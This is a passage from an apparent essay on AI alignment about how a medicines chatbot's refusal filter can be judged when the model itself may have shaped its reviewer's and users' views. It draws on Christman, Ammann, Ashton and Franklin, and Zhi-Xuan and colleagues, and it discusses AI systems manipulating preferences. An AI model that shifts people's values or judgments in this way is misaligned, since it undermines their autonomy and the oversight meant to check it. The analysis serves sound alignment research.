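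Christman doesn't accept an outside list of forbidden influences as the solution. He says that for any process a critic considers a threat to autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. A reviewer might decide, after careful thought, that the model knows more about sedatives than she does, and copy its labels from then on. On Christman's view, the copied standard could be her own. But her labels wouldn't help the company check the model, because she would copy its mistakes too. So a standard can be the judge's own even if her agreement with it gives no reason to think it is safe.

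### People affected by the standard

Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) argues that some changes in a person's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems may both cause illegitimate changes, for example by making predictions that influence people, and prevent legitimate ones. A company that froze the reviewer's first standard to protect her from influence would risk preventing legitimate change, because she could no longer correct that standard.

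Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that preventing preference manipulation in recommender systems requires knowledge of users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their own preferences should change. Such knowledge would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since Diana might want to become someone who exercises, while Bob might not want to come to believe the theories. But a system can influence meta-preferences too. If Bob, once influenced, is also glad to be someone who believes the theories, the designers still have to decide whether to use his meta-preferences from before or after the influence.

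*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in that role have negotiated and agreed on. For the medicines chatbot, these people might include patients, pharmacists and doctors as well as the company. This addresses the gap in the fourth premise, because the reviewer would apply a standard that she had not set alone. Her agreement with the filter would then be evidence that the filter follows the negotiated standard, as long as her reading of that standard had not drifted.

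Negotiation can be circular in the same way as a single judge's approval. If most of the patients and doctors already use the chatbot every day, it may have changed their views on which answers are normal. By Williams's principle, their agreement would then be weak support for the filter that helped produce it. Including people who rarely use the chatbot would help, although they may know less about what frank answers are good for. Somebody also has to decide who takes part and how to resolve disagreements, since retraining can't determine either.

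Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive notion of the best policy for a person whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone considers acceptable, without a general theory of which wishes count, and an AI system might do the same. For the medicines filter, the company could rule out thresholds that depend on false beliefs, hidden evidence or an order of questions that the reviewer would object to. Several thresholds would probably remain, and the people the filter affects could choose among them.
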